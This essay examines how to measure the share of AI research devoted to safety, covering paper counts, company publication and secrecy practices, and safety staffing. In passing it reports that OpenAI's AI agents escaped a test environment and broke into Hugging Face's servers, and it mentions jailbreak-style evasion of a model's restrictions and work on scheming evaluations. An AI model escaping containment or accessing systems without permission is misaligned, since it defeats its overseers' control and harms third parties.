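The tracker's narrow definition lowers its share. *Whose Safety?* suggests how large this effect can be by comparing its labels with those of an earlier study by Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness and all explainability work as safety. Of 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety, *Whose Safety?* put only 27 percent in its own safety class, with 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent in general machine learning.

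The tracker's choice of venues probably raises its share of safety papers. ETO's 1.8 million articles include much applied work. About a tenth of the articles are on AI in medicine, and a paper on reading X-rays seldom has safety as its main subject. The leading conferences concentrate on general methods and language models, where safety questions come up more often. Nobody has published a count that applies one definition to both collections, so the size of this effect is unknown.

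### Why more papers may not mean more effort

The growth of conferences explains little of the long-run rise in safety papers. Conferences have grown enormously, but if safety had kept its 2019 share of papers, the 2026 conferences would have contained about 40 safety papers instead of 999.

Growth in the size of the conferences explains more than half of the increase in safety papers over the latest year. By the totals in *Whose Safety?*, ICLR and ICML accepted 7,033 papers in 2025 and 11,979 in 2026, an increase of 70 percent. If safety's share at these two conferences in 2025 was 6.1 percent, as it was across all three conferences, they had about 430 safety papers that year. That number then grew by a factor of 2.3 in 2026, with a factor of 1.7 from the size of the conferences and 1.4 from safety's share.

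The number of safety papers can also rise because researchers change subject, without anyone doing more research. *Whose Safety?* counts an attack on an image classifier as reliability research but a similar attack on a language model as safety research. If a team studied attacks on image classifiers in 2021 and on chatbots in 2025, its later papers would count as new safety research, although the team had only followed the rest of the field to language models. Safety may have grown partly at the expense of neighbouring subjects. That would fit the AI Index, in which responsible AI as a whole has stayed near 8 percent of papers at the general conferences since 2019.

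Relabelling is harder to detect. In *Whose Safety?*, the share of papers that passed the first stage but failed the second stayed at about 1.5 to 2 percent, while the share that passed both rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. The fraction of first-stage papers that also passed the second therefore rose from about a quarter to about four fifths. If authors had merely started to mention safety in passing, the share that failed the second stage should have grown. This suggests that safety became more central to the papers, or at least to their titles and abstracts, which are all the model read.

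AI safety's popularity may also have attracted work that contributes little. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its collection as not substantive, and blames an academic system that rewards novelty and citations. This is the impression of someone who had worked on AI safety for about a month, so it isn't strong evidence about quality. But the incentive to seek novelty and citations is real, and it applies to every popular subject in AI.

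AI tools have made papers easier to write. *Whose Safety?* used Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, plan the structure, revise the text and help review the code, and other models to classify the papers. NeurIPS (2026) required submissions to its 2026 position paper track, which is for arguments about the field, to be substantially human-written, and the organisers warned of "an acute risk for the peer review system". Peer review may not limit the number of published papers. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025 and accepted 24.5 percent, about the same rate as in earlier years, so more submissions led to more accepted papers.

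If AI tools help all researchers equally, they inflate the number of safety papers but leave safety's share of the field's papers unchanged. They raise that share only if they help safety researchers more. This is plausible because many safety papers test existing models, and an AI agent can run such tests without the expense of training a large model. *Whose Safety?* found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics and only about 1 percent on studies of people.

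However, the effect would have to be huge to explain the whole trend. If the share of effort going to safety had stayed the same, AI tools would have had to multiply safety researchers' output by nearly six times as much as everyone else's to raise safety's share of papers from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 8.3 percent in 2026. A smaller advantage is more plausible. If safety received a steady 5 percent of the effort, and AI tools doubled safety researchers' output while raising everyone else's by 50 percent, safety's share of papers would rise from 5 to 6.6 percent.

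## Comparing safety with other work inside one company

To tell whether safety is becoming a larger part of a particular company's work, an analyst also has to count the company's other work, because growth across the field can't show this. Lennart Finke tried to make this comparison for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, published in January 2026.

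### A count of 378 publications

Finke wrote a program to go through the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and DeepMind's index of publications.

| Company | Items collected | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023–2025 | 78 |

The program recorded each item's title and date. A Gemini model then used the title to estimate the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no.

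For each company, Finke then fitted a curve showing how likely a publication was to be about safety over time. The curve is made of straight lines joined end to end (a piecewise-linear spline), so it can change direction without jumping. Finke also calculated 90 percent confidence intervals around each curve.

Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke most, because people in AI safety generally rank Anthropic above the other two. Finke called the fall very robust and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

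Finke was much less sure that these shares reflected the companies' priorities. Finke thought the analysis's biggest fault was giving every item equal weight. It counted a paper added to an index the same as a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seemed to have a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's share may have fallen because the people behind products such as Claude Code had become more vocal, while safety's share of the research stayed the same. The companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Finke suggested using preprints instead of blog posts, and recommended the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better comparison.

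OpenAI's small numbers make its safety share very hard to estimate. If three of its six posts in a year are about safety, the 90 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 15 to 85 percent. Fitting a curve narrows this range by using data from neighbouring years, but that helps only if the share changes smoothly.

Rounding also loses information. If Gemini rates a title as 45 percent likely to be about safety, 35 percent capabilities and 20 percent something else, the post counts as non-safety even though safety is the most likely subject. Adding up the probabilities instead of rounding them would avoid this.

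### The blog that the program missed

One reader pointed out that the program seemed to have read Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment blog. The blog lists 6 entries for 2023 and 37 for 2025, so the number of missed posts probably grew over the same years in which Anthropic's measured share fell. Some of these entries also appear on the main site, but the reader supplied a Claude-generated list of 14 research posts that appeared only on the blog, 12 from 2025 and two from late 2024.

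Finke's post doesn't give yearly totals, so I use invented numbers to show how much the omission could matter. Suppose Anthropic's main page had 20 posts in 2023, 15 of them on safety, and 40 posts in 2025, 16 of them on safety. Safety's share would have fallen from 75 to 40 percent. Adding the 12 missing safety posts raises the 2025 share to 54 percent, so the omission would account for about two fifths of the fall. Accounting for the whole fall would take 56 missing posts, more than the blog published that year.

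Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version that would include Anthropic's blog. Adding the blog is easy, but including informal work only for Anthropic will bias the comparison in its favour. DeepMind's researchers post their informal work on outside forums, and OpenAI now has an alignment blog too. Including OpenAI's blog will raise the company's safety share from 2026 onward even if its researchers do the same work as before.

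### What else DeepMind publishes

Another objection was that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. Companies have little reason to keep such work secret, so counting it makes safety look like a smaller part of DeepMind's research than it would if safety were compared only with language-model work.

The index that Finke used, Google DeepMind's *Publications*, listed 269 items in early December 2026. The 30 most recent, dated from February to November, allow a partial check. Judging by their titles, they divide roughly as follows.

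| Subject | Titles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour by models | 3 | "Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity" |
| Other safety work, such as finding harmful outputs from image generators | 4 | "Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters" |
| Borderline | 4 | "Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative" |
| Abilities and design of models | 7 | "Video models are in-context learners" |
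| Economics, consciousness, human behaviour, science and other subjects | 12 | "Economic Policy for AGI" |

Safety makes up 10 percent of these titles under a narrow definition, 23 percent under a broader one, and 37 percent with the borderline papers included. Only two titles are clearly about science unrelated to current AI models, one on combinatorial optimisation and one on how memory affects human learning. Removing them raises the 23 percent figure to 25 percent. The objection therefore makes little difference to the 2026 papers, though it could matter more for the earlier ones that Finke counted. Removing all 12 papers in the last row would raise the 23 percent figure to 39 percent.

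An analyst can fix this problem by sorting the papers by topic and leaving out those unrelated to general-purpose AI. Titles alone aren't enough to sort them. For example, one of the 30 papers, "Dynamic Reflections: Probing Video Representations with Text Alignment", uses "alignment" to mean matching video to text.

Another weakness of the index is that Google DeepMind presents it as only a selection of its research. The index grew by 36 items after Finke's count, while researchers across Google had more than 130 papers at a single conference in 2026. Finke thought DeepMind's safety share was closer to the real division of researchers' time than the other two companies' shares were. That may be right, but only if the index includes similar proportions of DeepMind's safety papers and its other papers.

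### The unpublished denominator

The most serious objection was that the companies publish little of their work on frontier language models. A reader argued that the important question is how much of that work is about safety, and that it can't be answered from public sources.

Finke replied that successful results should at least become public after about six months. If so, the distortion would be modest. Suppose a company produces 20 safety papers and 80 other papers this year, its other work is growing by 50 percent a year, and it holds back only the other work, for six months. Outsiders would see about 65 other papers this year, and safety's share would appear to be 23 percent instead of 20.

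The reader answered that frontier companies rarely share research that makes their best models more capable. That fits Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, which reported that after ChatGPT's release, top AI firms asked employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

Anthropic sorts the posts on its website by team. In late 2026, the seven teams had 221 posts in total, assuming that no post appears under two teams.

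| Teams counted as safety | Posts | Share of all 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 51 | 23% |
| Alignment and interpretability | 86 | 39% |
| Those two and the Frontier Red Team, which tests what AI systems can do | 124 | 56% |
| Those three and societal impacts | 149 | 67% |

The remaining 72 posts come from the economics, engineering and science teams. None of the seven teams is described as working to make Claude more capable, although Anthropic obviously employs people to do that. An outsider's estimate of the safety share can range from 23 to 67 percent depending on the definition used, but it will leave out those people's work under any definition.

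Of the ten newest publications on Anthropic's *Research* page in July 2026, three were about the economy and how people use Claude at work, three were about robots and drones, and one was about biology. The other three covered a way to switch off dangerous knowledge in a model, the internal workings of language models, and Claude's values. A safety share based on this list would mostly compare safety research with economics and robotics, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about how Anthropic divides its researchers between safety and training the next model.

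Better data collection can fix the first two problems but not this one, because searching more websites or using a better classifier won't find capabilities research that a company never releases.

### How publication rates change the share

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a company finishes R research projects in a year, and a fraction S of them are about safety. It publishes a fraction p of its safety projects and a fraction q of its other projects. It therefore publishes R × S × p safety projects and R × (1 − S) × q others. Dividing the safety publications by all publications cancels R and leaves

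published share = (S × p) ÷ (S × p + (1 − S) × q)

Suppose a company has 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. This is close to Gan's assumption that safety gets about 9 percent of the computing power used for research. If the company publishes half of its safety projects and half of the rest, outsiders see 5 safety papers and 45 others, so safety's published share is 10 percent, the same as its true share.

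Suppose the company decides its other research is too valuable to publish and cuts q from 50 to 10 percent. Outsiders then see 5 safety papers and 9 others. The published share rises to 36 percent, although nobody at the company has changed what they work on.

Secrecy doesn't distort the share if it affects all research equally. If the company had cut both rates to 10 percent, it would have published 1 safety paper and 9 others, and safety's published share would still be 10 percent. The distortion depends only on the publication rate for safety work divided by the rate for other work (p/q).

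### When the share falls while safety work grows

The published share can also mislead by falling when a company does more safety research. Suppose the company with 5 safety papers and 9 others doubles its safety work the next year and publishes 10 safety papers, along with 9 others again. That year it also starts listing product announcements and customer studies on its research page, and adds 31 of them. Safety papers are then 10 of the year's 50 items, so the published share falls from 36 to 20 percent.

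Company research pages contain many posts that are not about safety. Of nine recent entries on OpenAI's research page in December 2026, only one, on monitoring for misaligned models, is plainly about safety. The others include the release of GPT-6.2, a post on how ChatGPT helps engineers design circuit boards, and a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare. A post on repairing security flaws in Linux might count as safety research under a broad definition.

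Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. The growth of its alignment blog suggests that it published more safety work while the safety share Finke measured fell. Even allowing for the lower standard for blog posts, the figures fit a cut in safety research no better than they fit Finke's innocent explanation, that Anthropic added other kinds of posts.

An analyst can largely avoid this problem by removing product announcements and showing the number of safety publications next to their share of the total. Readers can then see when the share has fallen even though the company is publishing more safety research.

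### What one published share can mean

Turning the formula around gives the true share that would produce a given published share:

S = (published share × q) ÷ (published share × q + (1 − published share) × p)

Suppose an analyst finds that 40 percent of a company's publications are about safety. The true share depends heavily on the two publication rates.

| Safety work published (p) | Other work published (q) | True safety share (S) |
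|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 18% |
| 30% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 80% | 8% | 6% |

A company with the same published share could be spending more than half its research effort on safety, or about a sixteenth. The first row might describe a company that publishes its science freely but puts its safety research through a long review. The last rows would fit a company that publishes most of its safety research but almost nothing about how it builds its models. Nobody outside the companies knows which row is right. The same uncertainty applies to the safety share that Strauss and colleagues calculated for five companies.

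These differences can also reverse a ranking of companies. Suppose that 20 percent of one company's research is about safety, and that it publishes safety and other work at the same rate. A second company's true share is 10 percent, but it publishes safety work at five times the rate of other work. Their published shares are 20 and 36 percent, so the second company appears to focus much more on safety, even though its true share is half as large. Finke's comparison of the three companies has this weakness even if every title is classified correctly.

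### When a trend is still informative

Trends within one company are safer than comparisons between companies, because the publication rates don't have to be equal or even known. They only have to stay in the same proportion. This is easiest to see with odds, meaning the number of safety projects for each other project:

published odds = true odds × (p ÷ q)

If p ÷ q stays the same, the published odds and the true odds change by the same factor. Suppose safety's share of published work rises from 20 to 50 percent, so its odds rise fourfold, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1. If the company publishes safety work and other work equally often, the true share also rises from 20 to 50 percent. If it publishes safety work five times as often as other work, the true share rises from about 5 to 17 percent. The true shares differ greatly between the two cases, but in both, safety becomes a much larger part of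 the company's research.

The same calculation shows how much the publication rates would have to change to explain the whole trend. For a rise from 20 to 50 percent, p ÷ q would have to become four times as large, as it would if the company cut the publication rate for other work from 40 to 10 percent. That could easily happen over several years as a research laboratory turns into a commercial business, but it is less likely from one year to the next unless the company changes its policy. For a rise from 20 to 25 percent, p ÷ q would have to increase by only a third, so a slight rise like the one Finke found at DeepMind is very weak evidence about the company's priorities.

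Growing secrecy about capabilities research raises safety's share of published research. OpenAI's share rose while the leading companies were becoming more secretive, so some rise was likely even if its priorities stayed the same. But if a company withholds a growing share of its capabilities research and no more of its safety research, a fall in safety's published share means that the true share must have fallen too. Anthropic's decline could therefore be the most informative of Finke's three results, though someone would first have to add the alignment blog to the count, remove the posts on products and economics, and check that the decline is still there.

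An analyst can also avoid the unpublished denominator by asking only whether the company is doing more safety research than before, which doesn't depend on q. If a company published 20 safety papers in one year and 60 of similar size a few years later, it must have finished at least 60 safety projects in the later year. It could have finished as many in the earlier year only if it published a third or less of them. An insider's rough estimate of the earlier publication rate might be enough to rule that out, even if the company revealed nothing about its capabilities research.

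## Finding out how much is withheld

No public record lists the research that frontier companies finish but never release. Outsiders have to estimate how often the companies publish safety research (p) and other research (q) from staff accounts, company statements, and changes in the number of papers. There is fairly strong evidence that companies have become more secretive about capabilities research, and some admit it. The evidence about safety research is weaker, and the companies dispute much of it.

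### Tighter rules on publishing

Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that leading AI companies had told some employees to stop publishing. The examples came from capabilities research. Google had shared little about how its Gemini models worked, and OpenAI released very little about its most advanced systems. Meta was the exception. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, said that big technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. A company can therefore withhold its most valuable findings without publishing many fewer papers.

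Anthropic's position in 2024 was that it would publish all its safety research but withhold capabilities findings for competitive reasons. A year earlier, it had said it withheld them to avoid speeding up capabilities progress. Withholding them for either reason lowers q. If Anthropic has kept its promise on safety, p is close to 100 percent, and its safety publications are a good guide to how many safety projects it finishes, though safety's share of its publications would still overstate safety's share of its research. Outsiders can't check the promise, and a company may not regard a failed experiment or an internal test as research it ought to publish.

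The most detailed account of new publication rules concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025, Heikkilä and Morris, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported in the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the 2017 transformer paper today.

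Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers whose innovations competitors could use, or papers that made Gemini look worse than other models. An unflattering comparison could well be safety research, for example if it showed that Gemini was easier to misuse. The researchers also said the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The rules therefore probably lowered both publication rates, though the emphasis on competitors suggests they lowered q more. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the changes helped researchers by giving them clarity early.

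A six-month embargo only delays papers, so by itself it causes a temporary dip in the count. Suppose a company finishes 100 strategic papers a year, spread evenly, and starts an embargo on January 1. Only the 50 papers it finishes by the end of June come out that year. The next year it releases the 50 delayed papers and 50 new ones, so the count returns to 100. If output stays low for several years, the company must be rejecting papers or doing less publishable research.

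Safety information can also arrive late or with little detail. In 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released a six-page model card, a short form of system card, three weeks after making Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available as a preview. The lawmakers complained that the card lacked any substantive detail about outside testing. Google DeepMind stood by its practices. A company can therefore publish a safety document that omits much of what outsiders want to know, and a count would still include it.

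### Disputed findings at OpenAI

Several of the best-known disputes over suppressed research concern OpenAI, and they are mostly about policy and economics. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AI as capable as people, left in October 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports Brundage saying that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* includes a milder passage, in which Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications drew scrutiny from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. OpenAI praised his plan to do independent research and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models.

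Meyer also recalls that Sam Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner also co-wrote CSET's first count of safety research. The disputed paper came from outside OpenAI's research teams, so it is evidence of how the company's leader reacted to criticism, not of how much of its own research the company published.

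A second departure, in September 2025, concerned research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, wrote in a farewell message that its economics team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), a summary of a Wired investigation. Anonymous sources told Wired that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economics work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but that people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes because it also put AI into the world.

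OpenAI now has outside economists who join part-time to lead their own work, which supports the claim that it has expanded its research. But a company can do more research and still withhold the results that embarrass it.

The most specific allegations came from the New York Times in 2026. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders recounts anonymous claims that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had killed or sidelined five research projects. The projects covered AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the divide between urban and rural users, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. The sources also described a rule against releasing anything about a problem until the company had a solution. Lehane did not deny that some research had lost priority, and described this as a preference for "applied physics, not theoretical physics".

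Few of these projects would count as safety research. ETO's definition would exclude most of them, though Strauss and colleagues' broader one might include the study of career advice. The allegations are therefore weak evidence about how often OpenAI publishes technical safety research. They also leave unclear which projects OpenAI cancelled, reducing the amount of research done, and which it finished but kept private, reducing the publication rate.

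Medicine has a partial remedy for this problem. Saunders notes that drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades, until reforms forced disclosure. Researchers now register many trials before they know the results, so anyone can count the registered trials that never reported results. AI companies have no equivalent register, so nobody can count their unreported studies this way.

Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which has published findings that make its own product look bad. In one study, some users regretted letting Claude guide personal decisions. In another, junior engineers using Claude Code finished tasks only slightly faster and understood the work less. These examples show that Anthropic releases some unwelcome results, but not what fraction it releases. Saunders also thinks that publishing bad news is partly how the company builds its brand.

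### Limits on what staff can say

Most of what outsiders know about publication rules comes from current and former employees, so restrictions on what employees can say also limit the evidence. In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers were petitioning the company to remove contract terms that forbid them to criticise it even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google said it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the terms against people who had left. It had begun removing the terms from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee suspected the terms were meant to intimidate people.

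A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests first, and feared that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking freely.

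Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious incident. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody in this dispute alleges that OpenAI blocked a paper, and METR published a detailed report on the incident in August. But a count based on affiliation would attribute that report to METR, even though it is about the behaviour of OpenAI's systems. If the dismissals make staff more cautious, outsiders may also learn less about research that never becomes a paper.

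### The fall in company papers after 2023

If companies are withholding more research, their paper counts should fall. Strauss and colleagues charted each institution's generative AI papers by year and found a broad decline between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and also point to its shift from pure research to developing the Gemini product.

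The chart also shows notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot business to protect. Over the same period, the number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by about 35 percent, so it would be odd for three leading universities to write fewer papers on the field's most popular subject. More likely, the database was still missing many papers from 2024, because the team stopped collecting data in March 2025. DeepMind's fall was larger, so something else may have contributed to it, but the data can't show how much of the fall came from secrecy.

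The chart combines safety and capabilities papers. Strauss and colleagues also looked at safety separately and found that the companies' work on alignment and testing had accelerated. Safety's share of published papers can rise sharply when a company publishes fewer papers on other subjects. Suppose a company publishes 45 safety papers and 255 others in one year, then 50 and 150 the next. Safety's share rises from 15 to 25 percent. If the company finished 105 more non-safety papers in the second year but withheld them, safety's share of all its finished papers was only 16 percent.

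Researchers may also have moved to work that doesn't produce papers. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays a July 2026 report that most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had been given other work within the past year. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) had already reported that Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted DeepMind would release projects like AlphaFold as readily under its new rules. If a company moves scientists into product development, it publishes fewer non-safety papers without withholding any. Safety papers then make up a larger share of what it publishes, even though its researchers spend no more of their time on safety.

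### Reasons to publish and to withhold

Delaney and colleagues considered what might lead companies to do different kinds of safety research. The incentives to publish that research differ somewhat from the incentives to do it, because a company can benefit from a finding without publishing it. The table shows how each motive is likely to change safety's share of what a company publishes.

| Motive | Main effect | Published safety share |
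|---|---|---|
| Keeping methods from rivals | Withholds capabilities research | Rises |
| Preventing misuse | Withholds dangerous findings of both kinds | Depends on which are more common |
| Avoiding lawsuits | Withholds evidence of harm from products | Usually falls |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Withholds poor results | Falls if they concern safety |
| Saving the cost of writing up | Leaves small projects unpublished | Depends on which projects are small |
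| Recruiting researchers | Releases both kinds | Moves closer to the true share |
| Building a reputation for safety | Releases favourable safety research | Rises |
| Satisfying regulators | Releases safety tests and safeguards | Usually rises |
| Helping others avoid accidents | Releases safety methods | Rises |

Competition probably has the largest effect. A new training method may be very valuable to a rival, while a company often loses little by sharing a safety technique. It may even gain if the technique helps prevent an accident at another company, since an accident at one could damage trust in all of them. This makes p higher than q, and the gap probably widened after ChatGPT made advances in language models so valuable.

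Lawsuits have the opposite effect because evidence of harm can cost a company money in court. Tech Policy Press cites a court ruling that Meta's leaders pressed internal researchers to change their work to limit the company's potential liability. That case concerned research on users' well-being, but an AI company that studies whether its chatbot harms people faces the same risk. Legal caution may be one reason Strauss and colleagues found so few company papers on AI in use, though the proportion of university papers on the subject was almost as small.

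Companies have a reason to publish capabilities research as well, because it helps them recruit. Many researchers need publications to advance their careers, and Albergotti notes that companies once lured academics with the promise that they could keep publishing. One DeepMind researcher said that being unable to publish was a "career killer", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. High pay may now partly make up for not being able to publish, but a company that publishes nothing will still be less attractive to people who might return to a university.

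The effort of writing up research matters most for small projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced that effort for safety research by opening alignment blogs for informal findings, which raises p without necessarily raising q.

These motives suggest that safety's share of published research overstates its share of all company research, and that the overstatement has grown since 2022. Its size is unknown because none of the accounts gives a publication rate. The motives also affect which safety research companies publish. A company has more reason to release a new safety method than evidence that its own product hurts people. Two companies with the same value of p may therefore publish very different kinds of safety findings.

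### When withholding is safer

Withholding some papers may reduce risk. A paper that explains how to train a more capable model can help competitors move faster, which leaves less time to develop safeguards. But withholding it also lowers the company's q, which makes its published safety share harder to interpret.

The argument can also apply to safety research. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards helps developers repair them, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. If developers can fix the weakness before others exploit it, the company can tell those affected in private and publish after the repair. But a detailed paper could do more harm than good when no repair is available.

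A similar concern already affects the release of models. Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to a small group of trusted organisations because it was so capable at hacking, according to Morningstar's *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*. A paper is usually less dangerous than a model, but one with detailed instructions for finding or using security flaws could carry some of the same risk.

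Important safety findings can also reach governments without appearing in a paper. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. Sherwood News relays a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed discussions between Amazon's chief executive and officials. Amazon's researchers said they had evaded some of Fable 5's restrictions with specific prompts. Anthropic played down the weakness and said other leading models could have it too. However severe the weakness was, the finding had a large effect, and a count of published research would miss it.

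Secrecy also harms safety. Other developers can't adopt a safeguard they have never heard of, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in a test they haven't seen. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that the lack of openness had already held back academic research. A company can also cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for withholding research to protect its commercial interests. Releasing the main finding without the dangerous details would often avoid most of these problems, and would leave a public record that an analyst could count.

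## Checking paper counts against other signs of safety effort

Outsiders don't know what share of their research the companies publish. To check whether paper counts follow safety effort, an analyst therefore needs a second measure that doesn't depend on publication, such as staff or computing power. The analyst then compares the two over the same years and tries to explain any gap.

A company that doubles both its safety staff and its safety papers has probably expanded its safety research. If staff double while papers stay level, the company may be withholding more of its research, working on longer projects, or hiring people who run safeguards instead of doing research. Any measure used to check the paper count should have different weaknesses from it, because two measures that both depend on disclosure can rise together just because a company becomes more open.

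### What the AI Safety Index adds

Paper counts could be checked against the AI Safety Index, which Finke recommended over a count of publications. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July 2026. It covers nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) and uses evidence up to June 3. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains. Seven experts graded the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+.

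One indicator counts each company's published research on extreme risks, including interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and ways to supervise very capable systems. It excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucination, and model cards.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total | Total in December 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | 34 |
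| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The other four companies have no papers in the collection. The papers up to July 2025 come from Zach Stein-Perlman's tracker, and the institute's staff added later ones, so some of the changes in 2025 could be due to the change of collector. The July totals exceed the December totals by 36 papers, but only 24 papers date from 2026. The other 12 either came out in the last weeks of 2025 or were missed in the earlier search.

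The three leading companies published 22 of these papers in 2023 and 38 in 2025, an increase of 73 percent. Over the same period, safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences rose more than sevenfold, which fits the earlier finding that most of the growth came from outside the companies. Anthropic ranks first in the index but behind both Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the conference tracker's any-affiliation count. One likely reason is that Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website.

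The research indicator belongs to the existential safety domain, along with indicators for a company's safety strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in this domain, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. According to the index's text, no company exceeds a C-, but the highest grade it lists is a D+.

Reviewers gave some credit for the volume of research. According to the Future of Life Institute, the three leaders scored above the rest only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. But reviewers doubted that the research addressed the main dangers. One objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention" and because studying a model's internals ignores how people use it. Another said some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and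 cyberattacks, arguably happened because models were too compliant with users. More alignment research of the usual kind might not prevent those harms.

The grades don't follow the paper counts closely. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute scored Anthropic 1.22 for existential safety, Google DeepMind 1.15 and OpenAI 1.00, the same order as their paper totals. But xAI scored 0.40 with no papers, while Alibaba Cloud scored zero with two. By July, OpenAI had a higher grade than Google DeepMind with 12 fewer papers.

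The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the papers affected the grades. If reviewers weighted the four indicators equally, research output would determine a quarter of one domain grade, or about 4 percent of the overall grade. The index is a better guide than a paper count to a company's safety practices as a whole, but it is a poor check on the count because the overall grade hardly depends on research and the domain grade isn't independent of the count, which reviewers saw before grading.

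### Safety staff and vacancies

Counting safety staff avoids the main weakness of counting papers, because a company that withholds a paper still employs the people who wrote it. But the numbers are hard to get. The index's survey asks companies how many full-time technical staff work on their safety research teams. Five companies answered the 2026 survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure.

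Z.ai reported 20 to 30 safety staff in 2025 and "10+" in 2026. The first figure covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while the second covered a single Safety Center, so the apparent fall may only reflect a change in which teams it counted as safety staff. The center works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, which may be why Z.ai has safety staff but no papers in the index.

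Outsiders have tried to estimate the missing figures. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) reported roughly 373 full-time safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These figures come from *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. Mentat points out that the count doesn't define safety work.

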